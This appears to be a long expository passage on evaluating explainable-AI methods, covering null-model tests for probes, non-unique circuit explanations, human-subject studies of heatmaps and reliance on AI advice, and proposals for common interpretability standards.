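Suppose a probe gets 80% of sentences right on the trained network, where guessing would get 50%. On 20 random networks, the probe averages 74%, and on one of them it reaches 81%. This gives p = 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Training seems to account for only about six of the 30 points by which the probe beats guessing.

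The real BERT gave a similar result. The researchers trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences and compared them with probes on 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so there may be an effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

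For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers do better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the words when they enter the network, and remains after passing through random layers.

A third experiment tested the claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers gave Pythia-160m the names of places and trained probes to predict their latitude and longitude. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which dropped to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training those layers had added information about location, but much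 of it was already in the embeddings.

A null model should lack exactly what the claim says is there, and should otherwise be as similar to the real system as possible.

| Claim | Suitable null model |
|---|---|
| Training put this information into the network | The same architecture with all weights random |
| The later layers improve on what the embeddings contain | Trained embeddings with random later layers |
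| The probe has found a real link between activity and labels | The same network with shuffled labels |
| Individual units represent the concept | The layer's activity after a random rotation, which mixes the units but keeps the information |
| The autoencoder has learned its features | An autoencoder with random directions |

The test usually takes modest computation, since the trained model doesn't have to be retrained. With 20 null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the 5% threshold. But as with the salmon, running many tests makes false positives more likely. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers, each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models.

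*The Dead Salmons* itself calls this kind of check a low bar. Beating a null model shows that the trained network contains something the null model lacks, but the proposed explanation of it may still be wrong.

### When the evidence fits several explanations

An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one of the kind we are looking for that fits the available evidence. The term comes from statistics, where it describes quantities that enough data would determine. If an explanation isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't make it so. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two ways in which explanations can fail to be identifiable.

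*Underspecification* means that many accounts fit the same data. For example, the outputs of Hupkes and colleagues' arithmetic network fitted both the recursive and the cumulative strategy. Looking at internal activity doesn't always solve the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a language model. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights, yet they shared just 30% of their features. A list of features from one autoencoder is therefore a poor candidate for the definitive list of the model's features.

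In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers have switched off components that seemed important and found that the behaviour continued because others took over. They call this the "hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads.

Researchers can address underspecification by narrowing the class of explanations they accept, for instance by allowing only simple probes. Overdetermination instead requires more varied experiments on the network.

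### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass the usual tests. Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so they used networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

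They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign a logical step, such as AND or OR, to every unit so that the steps fit the unit's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could hold the intermediate values. Requiring perfect interchange intervention accuracy, they found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

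The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because it had less spare capacity. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

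Some of these rivals are less different than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list the algorithms that fit another of their XOR networks. In one, a unit computes "A or B", and in another the same unit computes "neither A nor B", which carries the same information with 0 and 1 swapped. But other algorithms on the list put the "A or B" step in different units, so they differ on which unit matters. XOR is also an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has very little behaviour to reproduce, and the exact numbers are a poor guide to language models. Still, anyone who claims that larger models have unique explanations would have to show why.

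### Explanations as fitted models

*The Dead Salmons* proposes to treat every explanation as a simpler model that researchers fit to the network, much as a statistician fits a line to data points. Researchers should declare three things:

- μ, the queries the explanation should answer and how much each one counts. A query can be about ordinary behaviour or about an intervention, such as "What would the output be if this unit were off?"
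- E, the class of explanations they will accept, such as linear probes or circuits.
- D, the measure of error between the explanation's answer and the network's.

The total error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation in E is the one with the smallest error, L(e). If even that error is large, E contains no good explanation. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the task isn't identifiable.

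The paper's minimal case of overdetermination is easy to adapt to a bank. Suppose a network refuses every applicant with an unpaid debt, and 20% of applicants have one. Two internal units, A and B, each switch on when the applicant has an unpaid debt, and the network refuses the applicant if either is on. The candidate explanations are circuits made of A, B, both or neither. To see what a circuit predicts, we switch off every unit outside it.

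The table gives the share of applicants for whom each circuit predicts the wrong decision. In the last column, all five queries count equally.

| Circuit | No intervention | A forced off | A forced on | B forced off | B forced on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

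If μ contains only the network's ordinary decisions, three circuits predict every decision correctly. Preferring the smallest doesn't help, because "A only" and "B only" are equally small. Only the circuit with both units also predicts the results of all the interventions. When B is forced on, for example, the network refuses everybody, but "A only" still predicts that the 80% without debts will get their loans.

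This worked because we knew which units to force on and off. In a large network, the hard part is finding interventions that distinguish the rival explanations. Dropping the awkward queries from μ does not help, because an explanation that answers every query perfectly also answers any subset of them perfectly.

Researchers can also cheat by choosing E so that their favourite explanation wins. The framework makes this choice visible but doesn't prevent it. If a team considered only two algorithms, readers can treat that limit as an assumption instead of a discovery.

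### Can several explanations be right at once?

According to what philosophers call explanatory pluralism, a network may not need a single correct explanation. This is clearly right when explanations answer different questions, such as those an engineer and an applicant might ask about the same loan score. But Méloux and colleagues anticipated this objection and fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation, so most of the rivals they counted do contradict one another.

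A pragmatist can still ask why this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Explanations of a network could be interchangeable in the same way if they all let people predict and control it.

This is a good answer when the rival explanations give the same predictions for everything their user will do. Someone who only wants to predict which applicants the bank will refuse can use "A only" or "B only" and will never be wrong. An engineer who wants to stop the refusals can't, because "A only" implies that switching off A will stop them, when B would still cause the same people to be refused. An overseer who uses an explanation to predict a model's behaviour in new situations has a similar problem, because rivals whose predictions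 have matched on every test so far may differ on the next case.

A useful explanation still needs to be compared with a null model. If a list of features helps engineers fix faults, they should check that a list from a random autoencoder wouldn't have helped just as much. Identifiability matters even more to someone who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm, because the evidence has to single out that algorithm.

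When the evidence fits several explanations, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. "Either A or B is enough" is more useful to the engineer than a confident claim about A, because it shows that both units must be removed to stop the behaviour. A list of 45,543 explanations is too long to use, but researchers can look for what the explanations have in common. If every circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains a certain unit, removing that unit will break the behaviour, whichever circuit is the right one.

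## Whether people understand the model better

Even a correct explanation with no rivals can fail if its reader can't follow it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have to test people to find out whether this has happened, but few XAI papers include such tests.

### What researchers can measure

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they test what someone who understands a model should be able to do, or ask people whether they understand it. Suppose a loan officer has spent a week reading explanations of the bank's risk model. The table lists five things researchers could then measure, which overlap with the measures DARPA's evaluators chose.

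| Measure | What the loan officer does | How to do well without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's decisions on new applicants | Remember what kind of applicant it usually refuses |
| Describing the rule | States what the model bases its refusals on | Repeat the wording of an explanation |
| Decision quality | Decides who will repay, with the model's advice | Follow a good model blindly |
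| Appropriate reliance | Accepts the advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong | Know the applicants personally |
| Self-reported understanding | Rates statements such as "I understand how the model works" | Be overconfident |

People can get better at predicting a model without making better decisions, because the two tasks require different knowledge. A loan officer who has worked out that the model refuses every applicant from a certain district can predict those refusals perfectly. But the officer still doesn't know which of those applicants would have repaid, so the bank's decisions may not improve.

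Even measures that concern only people's understanding of the model can give different results. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heatmaps made by relevance propagation. The heatmaps helped people identify some of the features that an image classifier responds to, but barely helped them predict its output for new images.

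Forward simulation is probably the best single test of whether somebody understands a model's behaviour, but an explanation can reveal the output they are supposed to predict. If a heatmap were red for every refusal and green for every approval, people could predict every output from the colour without learning anything about the model. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the explanations during the test or making sure they contain no hint of the output.

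### An experiment with explanations of known quality

An explanation's faithfulness is hard to vary in an experiment because nobody knows exactly what a trained network relies on. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the AI.

Their 200 participants looked at curves of 200 points each. Most of a curve was random movement, but somewhere in it the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide. The random movement produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap on the curve showed where it was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve.

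Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group saw heatmaps based on the exact position of the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct position. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same.

Participants first predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves, learning its decision after each one. They then predicted 20 more without this feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

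| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Average accuracy was also 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% than at 100%, but this comparison was inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a drop of nearly 15 points to a slight improvement.

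Baer and colleagues also ruled out a further drop in accuracy of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%, and they suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%. The lack of a further drop is weak evidence for this, since accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that it had little room to fall. Still, a fairly small error did a striking amount of damage, as the highlighted region at 70% still covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered.

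Scores varied widely around these averages. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. So worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who caught on.

Predicting well also did not always go with describing the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have learned to associate a shape with a class without being able to put it into words. In the 85% group, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly. These descriptions are a rough measure, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

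People's own ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the AI. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. With heatmaps at 70% and 55%, where the average participant did barely better than chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. The ratings were moderately correlated with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, but in most cases uncorrelated when they weren't. This suggests that people given faulty explanations can't count on feeling confused.

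### What the experiment leaves open

The simulated AI was always right, so anyone who learned to tell the two classes apart could also predict the AI. The experiment therefore can't separate understanding the AI from learning the task. It also can't show whether a correct explanation helps people notice when an AI is making mistakes, such as those caused by relying on a watermark.

Every group received heatmaps, so we don't know how people would have done without them. The worst heatmaps may have drawn attention away from the right place or just been useless. The researchers also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift, on one kind of data.

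Finally, the percentages measure overlap with a known answer. They can't be converted into scores like comprehensiveness or infidelity, so a developer can't use those scores to check whether a real technique is above the threshold.

### Do better scores mean better understanding?

Earlier studies used real classifiers and real techniques. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online for *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 723 of whom passed the study's checks. Participants studied photographs with a classifier's decisions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its decisions on new photographs without heatmaps.

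One classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers chose the photographs so that it was wrong about half of them, which meant that people couldn't predict its decisions well just by telling huskies from wolves. After three rounds of training, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its decisions. Those who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights broad regions of an image, correctly predicted 84.1%. This is good evidence that explanations can help people understand a model that is wrong, which the experiment with the curves couldn't test.

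Some heatmaps also helped people predict how a classifier told two families of leaves apart. But none of the six techniques helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show *where* in an image the important features are but not *what* they are. If a heatmap highlights the ears on both foxes, people still don't know whether the shape, size or colour of the ears made the difference. The participants who studied curves had a similar problem, since even with a perfect heatmap they had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

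The team then compared these results with Deletion, a common faithfulness score that measures how quickly the classifier's output falls as the highlighted pixels are removed. The score didn't predict which techniques helped people, and some of the best-scoring techniques were among the least useful.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a similar mismatch among 166 graduates in computing and related subjects. Participants looked at heatmaps and estimated how often a classifier was right about a given class of image. On average, their estimates were wrong by about 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Yet Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with scrambled weights, had the best values on four of the seven computed scores.

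For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, heatmaps that scored as more concise on one measure even went with worse estimates. A developer who optimised for that measure could make the heatmaps less helpful. The study used only 12 classes of image, so the individual correlations may not hold elsewhere.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 laypeople judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. The scores measured how well a heatmap matched the position of the object, and their correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 at best and often close to zero. Matching the object's position isn't the same as faithfulness, since a classifier may be relying on the background.

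For comparison, the same study tested heatmaps from a separate program that highlighted the most eye-catching object in each photograph without using the classifier. On a deliberately difficult mix of ordinary and manipulated photographs, people judged 72.1% of the labels correctly with these heatmaps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heatmap. On ordinary photographs, heatmaps added a few percentage points, but so did those made without the classifier, so the gain probably had little to do with the classifier's reasoning. On the difficult mix, people did better when shown three similar images from the training data, judging 76.1% of the labels correctly.

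Faithfulness may still matter despite these results. The techniques these studies compared also differ in how their heatmaps look and how complicated they are, and their scores were often close together. Baer and colleagues changed only the correctness of the explanations, and large errors did make a difference. The results are consistent with each other if a badly wrong explanation prevents understanding but small differences in score between passable techniques hardly matter.

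A standard can therefore treat a computed score as a reason to reject an explanation but not, by itself, as a reason to accept one. A developer who wants to use the score instead of testing people should first show that people do better with higher-scoring explanations of the same kind on a similar task. Even then, the result may not hold when the task changes slightly, for example from huskies to foxes.

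### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Participants in the study by Kares and colleagues made better estimates with Grad-CAM, but they were about equally satisfied with all three techniques and trusted the classifier about equally. Satisfaction ratings are much easier to collect than tests of what people learned from an explanation, but here they would not have revealed Grad-CAM's advantage.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand a model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, describes an experiment in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

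Some evidence also supports the worry that people prefer explanations that match their expectations. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photographs of animals and also said which parts of each animal were important for recognising it. Some of their preferences correlated strongly with these expectations, for instance about an elephant's trunk.

Satisfaction still matters, because people may ignore an explanation they find annoying. A standard could reasonably require that users find explanations tolerable to read, but a high satisfaction rating shouldn't count as proof that they understood the model.

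### When the advice is wrong

Most users want to know when to follow a model, rather than to predict it for its own sake. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they overrule wrong advice.

In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people given explanations in words followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average performance improved, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

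Whether this behaviour helps depends on how accurate the AI is. If its advice is right 90% of the time, the changes above would raise people's accuracy from about 67% to 71%. If its advice is right only 25% of the time, their accuracy would fall from 47.5% to 46.9%. An evaluation that uses a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations look helpful when they have only made people more likely to follow the AI's advice.

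*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, including incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can notice without knowing the right answer, so a more polished explanation of a wrong answer could do more harm.

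Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with dog pictures they had manipulated to fool the classifier. People were best at rejecting its wrong labels when they saw only its confidence score. Adding a heatmap or similar training images tended to make them agree with the classifier. The training images often showed a breed that a layperson could hardly distinguish from the dog's actual breed, so they looked like good evidence for the wrong label.

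DARPA's studies found explanations more helpful when the AI was wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, laypeople interpreted radiology reports. Sometimes, when the AI was wrong and they had initially been wrong too, seeing its explanation led them to the correct answer, perhaps because it made them reconsider their reasoning. A standard can't assume that this will happen, so it should require developers to test explanations on cases where the model is wrong and to report those results separately.

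### Do explanations improve decisions?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people chose between options. Each effect is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual results.

People who received both advice and explanations from an AI did much better than people who had no help, with an effect size of 0.52. The average person with this help would do better than about 70% of those without it, where no effect would mean 50%. But most of this benefit seems to come from the advice. Adding explanations to the advice had an effect of 0.09, which would put the average person ahead of about 54% of those who received only the advice.

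Even this may be too optimistic. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of how they assigned people to groups or reported results, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference. An earlier meta-analysis from 2022, which covered only nine articles, also found a small, non-significant effect of explanations over advice alone.

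Explanations may still help in some cases, even though the average effect is small, because the studies differed a lot in their tasks and designs. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether people understood the models better. It does show that a bank can't simply add SHAP scores to its software and expect loan officers to make better decisions.

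### Experts on medical tasks

Medicine has some of the best evidence on experts, and it includes clear successes. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. But only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The same doctors worked under both conditions, so experience from one may have affected their results in the other. Haag excluded such designs for this reason.

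Explanations also helped clinicians choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. According to *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, an AI's recommendations alone did little to improve clinicians' accuracy, but adding reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The paper suggests that doctors may be unwilling to accept advice from a black box. If so, the explanations worked by making doctors more willing to follow good advice. That is a benefit, but the same willingness could harm patients if the model were worse.

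Other results are easy to misread as evidence that explanations help. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be kept under control. Their accuracy rose from 57% with no help to 65% when they saw a model's predictions with SHAP scores, but the predictions alone might have produced the same improvement.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. This is roughly what one would expect if explanations help with some tasks and not others. A hospital would have to test them with its own doctors and model, and include a group that sees the model's advice without explanations.

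### Explanations that no layperson has to understand

Many explanations are meant for researchers or developers rather than patients or loan applicants. Moshkovitz and colleagues want more tests with people, but they exempt research on the inner workings of models when its main goal is scientific understanding. When developers use an explanation to repair a model, they can test the explanation by checking whether the repair worked.

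Stefanowski describes an example from a system called DetoxAI. Image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities' faces consistently labelled people wearing neckties as not smiling. The researchers used heatmaps to investigate this bias, and a version of relevance propagation to find the neurons most closely connected with it. They tried several ways of removing the unwanted concept without retraining the network from scratch. Most worked, and standard measures of fairness between groups improved.

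So heatmaps can be useful even if no layperson understands them, but the repair alone doesn't show how much the heatmaps contributed. A table of error rates would also have shown that the classifiers did badly on people with neckties, though it wouldn't have identified the neurons.

Experts do not always use explanations well. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68% of the labels correctly, while the six who saw similar training images judged 77% correctly. The groups were tiny, but the similar images seem to have helped more than Grad-CAM, even though these researchers knew Grad-CAM well.

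An automated monitor can read a network's internal activity and raise an alarm without a person looking at that activity. Researchers should judge it by how many dangerous cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Human understanding matters again when the alarm goes off and an engineer has to decide whether to shut the system down. If the monitor gives a reason for the alarm, researchers should test whether engineers make better decisions with that reason than with the alarm alone.

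## Whether one standard can serve every subfield

A heatmap for a radiologist, a circuit in a language model and an alarm from an automated monitor are all products of XAI, but researchers test them in very different ways. A common standard would let researchers compare results across subfields and notice when another subfield has already solved their problem. Several teams have proposed one. How well a common standard could work depends on how much the subfields have in common.

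### What each subfield accepts as evidence

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) compared how four research communities used the word "explain". They searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 and collected the words that appeared unusually often near "explain". Cognitive scientists used the word much more than the others, and they wrote about participants, tasks and effects. Language researchers wrote about features, examples and words, and neural-network researchers about methods, algorithms and results. Computer-vision researchers fell between the language and neural-network researchers.

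The search was crude, since it would also count a sentence like "we explain our notation below". But its results suggest that these communities already meant different things by "explanation" before XAI became a large field.

The subfields still differ. Of the recent machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 31% were about concept-based explanation, which describes a model in terms of concepts such as stripes rather than pixels. Another 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 18% about feature attribution, with some papers counted in more than one group. The table adds two subfields and shows what researchers in each subfield tend to accept as evidence.

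| Subfield | What it explains | What its researchers usually accept as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | One output, by its input features | Deleting features changes the output as the scores predict |
| Concept-based explanation | A model's activity or outputs, by concepts | The concepts are enough to recover the activity or the outputs |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The computation inside a network | Changing a component changes the behaviour as the account predicts |
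| Human-computer interaction | What people do with an explanation | People do a task better with the explanation than without it |
| Explanations in words | A model's answer, by reasons that a model writes | The reasons mention something known to have influenced the answer |

Comparison is harder because subfields use the same words differently. A "feature" is an input such as income in one subfield and a direction in a network's internal activity in another. "Complete" also varies in meaning. SHAP scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the output and a starting value. For Moshkovitz and colleagues, an explanation is complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. A heatmap that correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram is incomplete in this second sense if the radiologist has already found the lesion and needs to know whether it is dangerous.

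Research on circuits has yet another definition, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out. Let C be the circuit, M the whole network and F a measure of what they do. The circuit is complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set K of parts of the circuit, where C∖K is the circuit with K switched off and M∖K is the network with K switched off.

The bank's network refuses a loan if either unit A or unit B is on, and it refuses 20% of applicants. A circuit that contains only A reproduces every decision. But if we switch A off, the circuit refuses nobody, while the network still refuses 20% because of B, so the circuit is incomplete. A standard that only required explanations to be "complete" would mean different things in different subfields.

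### Two explanations of the same network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a dispute about a very small network, which is a good test case for any common standard. The network receives two reorderings of a set of, say, five cards and must output the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. Five cards have 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix, a table of numbers. The network multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

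In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded instead that the network keeps track of sets of reorderings that share an effect, such as moving the top card to third place. If the first reordering moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined reordering.

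Either method would solve the task, and both teams had evidence from inside the networks. But according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other, and researchers have no agreed criteria for choosing between them.

### Virtues from the philosophy of science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose to choose by *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. To be considered at all, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe a chain of causes step by step, and make testable predictions. Explanations that qualify can then compete on a longer list of virtues, including these:

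- *Accuracy* is the probability that the explanation gives to the data researchers have collected.
- *Simplicity* can mean positing few things, having a short description, or having a short program that generates the explanation.
- *Unification* means connecting different observations instead of accounting for each one separately.
- *Falsifiability* means making clear predictions that could turn out to be wrong.
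- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would increase log(accuracy) − complexity. If someone can patch an explanation whenever a prediction fails, and it gets no worse, it is easy to vary.

Unification can also be defined precisely. Suppose an explanation implies that a network will either succeed at both of two tasks or fail at both, with equal chances. Each success then has a probability of 0.5, so two successes would have a probability of 0.25 if the tasks were unrelated. Under the explanation, two successes have a probability of 0.5, which is twice as high. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the data that might turn up, measures how much the explanation unifies.

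Simplicity is harder to define because different measures can rank the same descriptions differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes a token with ten active features from a list of 4,000, and another uses nine from a list of 128,000. The second description uses fewer features, but it takes more bits. Picking out one feature takes about 17 bits from the longer list and 12 from the shorter one, so the second description takes about 153 bits and the first about 120, ignoring how strongly each feature is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for this field is an open question.

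They use the virtues to rate four methods:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups | Falsifiable, and as simple as the user wants | Gives no causal steps and is usually not very accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Falsifiable, and one list of features serves a whole layer | Easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the output and researchers can always add more |
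| Circuits | Falsifiable, with predictions about interventions | Little unification, since researchers mostly study each circuit separately, and few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to get useful results for much larger models |

Compact proofs test explanations that come from other methods. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, they would have to run the card network on all 14,400 pairs to get such a guarantee. Understanding the network lets them take shortcuts, and a better explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum with less computation.

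We probably can't choose between the two accounts of the card network using the list of virtues alone. Both are falsifiable, and which one is simpler may depend on whether we count matrices, sets or bits. Compact proofs give a much clearer answer. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either account, so they developed a new explanation that partly unifies the two. With it, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, using a calculation three times faster than checking every pair.

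Jaburi helped to develop compact proofs, so the high rating is not neutral. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that an account is false. But besides identifying the better account, the test showed that both left something out, and it gave a better result when the team found what was missing.

### Five dimensions and a joint protocol

Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate claims about a network's internal workings on five dimensions. They complain that researchers often apply different tests to methods that serve the same purpose. For example, people use both sparse autoencoders and circuits to steer a model's output, but researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct the network's activity and circuits by how much of its behaviour they preserve.

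| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlate the scores with what happens when the components change |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Count the inputs on which changing them makes a real difference |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with other random seeds or reworded inputs |
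| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Switch them off, then switch off everything else |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Compare how many errors people fix with and without it |

The measures of causal validity are *necessity*, the share of performance that the network loses without a circuit's components, and *sufficiency*, the share that remains when only those components are active. Suppose a network normally gets every answer right. If it gets 20% right without a circuit and 70% right with only that circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.8 and its sufficiency is 0.7. Barez and colleagues would also have researchers switch off an equal number of random components, to check that any damage comes from the circuit's particular components. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient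 at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

Under their protocol, researchers specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and what would count as success, then choose baselines, such as random directions in the network's activity, before running a method. Researchers then apply the method with several seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report every result, including failures and behaviour they can't explain.

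This would improve most papers, but some of the tests could fail to distinguish the two accounts of the card network. The accounts may name the same neurons and differ only about what those neurons compute. In that case, both get the same scores for necessity and sufficiency, because switching the neurons off does the same damage whichever account is right. Another test in the protocol could separate them. Researchers could copy the activity that supposedly means "the top card moves to third place" from one run to another and see whether the answer changes as that account predicts. Repeating the analysis on more networks might also show that each account fits some of them.

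The result would be a profile of each account, with no rule for weighing a more stable account against a more complete one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

They also say that strong methods should do well on all five dimensions, which seems too demanding. An account of the card network could be entirely correct even if only a mathematician can follow it, and an automated monitor doesn't need to be readable to catch dangerous behaviour.

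### A checklist, or a definition for each use

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer something more modest, a checklist of five questions about a paper:

1. Does it define its goal precisely, in terms of a use and the people involved?
2. Could an experiment refute its claims?
3. Do its tests of faithfulness fit the stated goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use?
5. Did people test the explanation in the intended setting, or did the researchers use a substitute they had validated?

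Earlier papers have met each of these requirements, though perhaps none has met them all. The two papers on the card network would do well on the second question and badly on the last two, because nobody uses a network that reorders five cards to make decisions. Since both would get much the same marks, the checklist can't settle the dispute between them. Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't intend it to, since they largely exempt basic research on how networks work. They also don't want a universal benchmark, because tasks and stakeholders differ too much.

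Haufe and colleagues think that each use needs its own definition of a correct explanation. They describe a regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's sex unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who wants to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to remove unused features. In their view, no single explanation can serve all three. They want researchers to first ask stakeholders what they need to know, turn this into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would then use theory and data with known answers to test whether the method solves the problem, and would consider further qualities, such as robustness, last.

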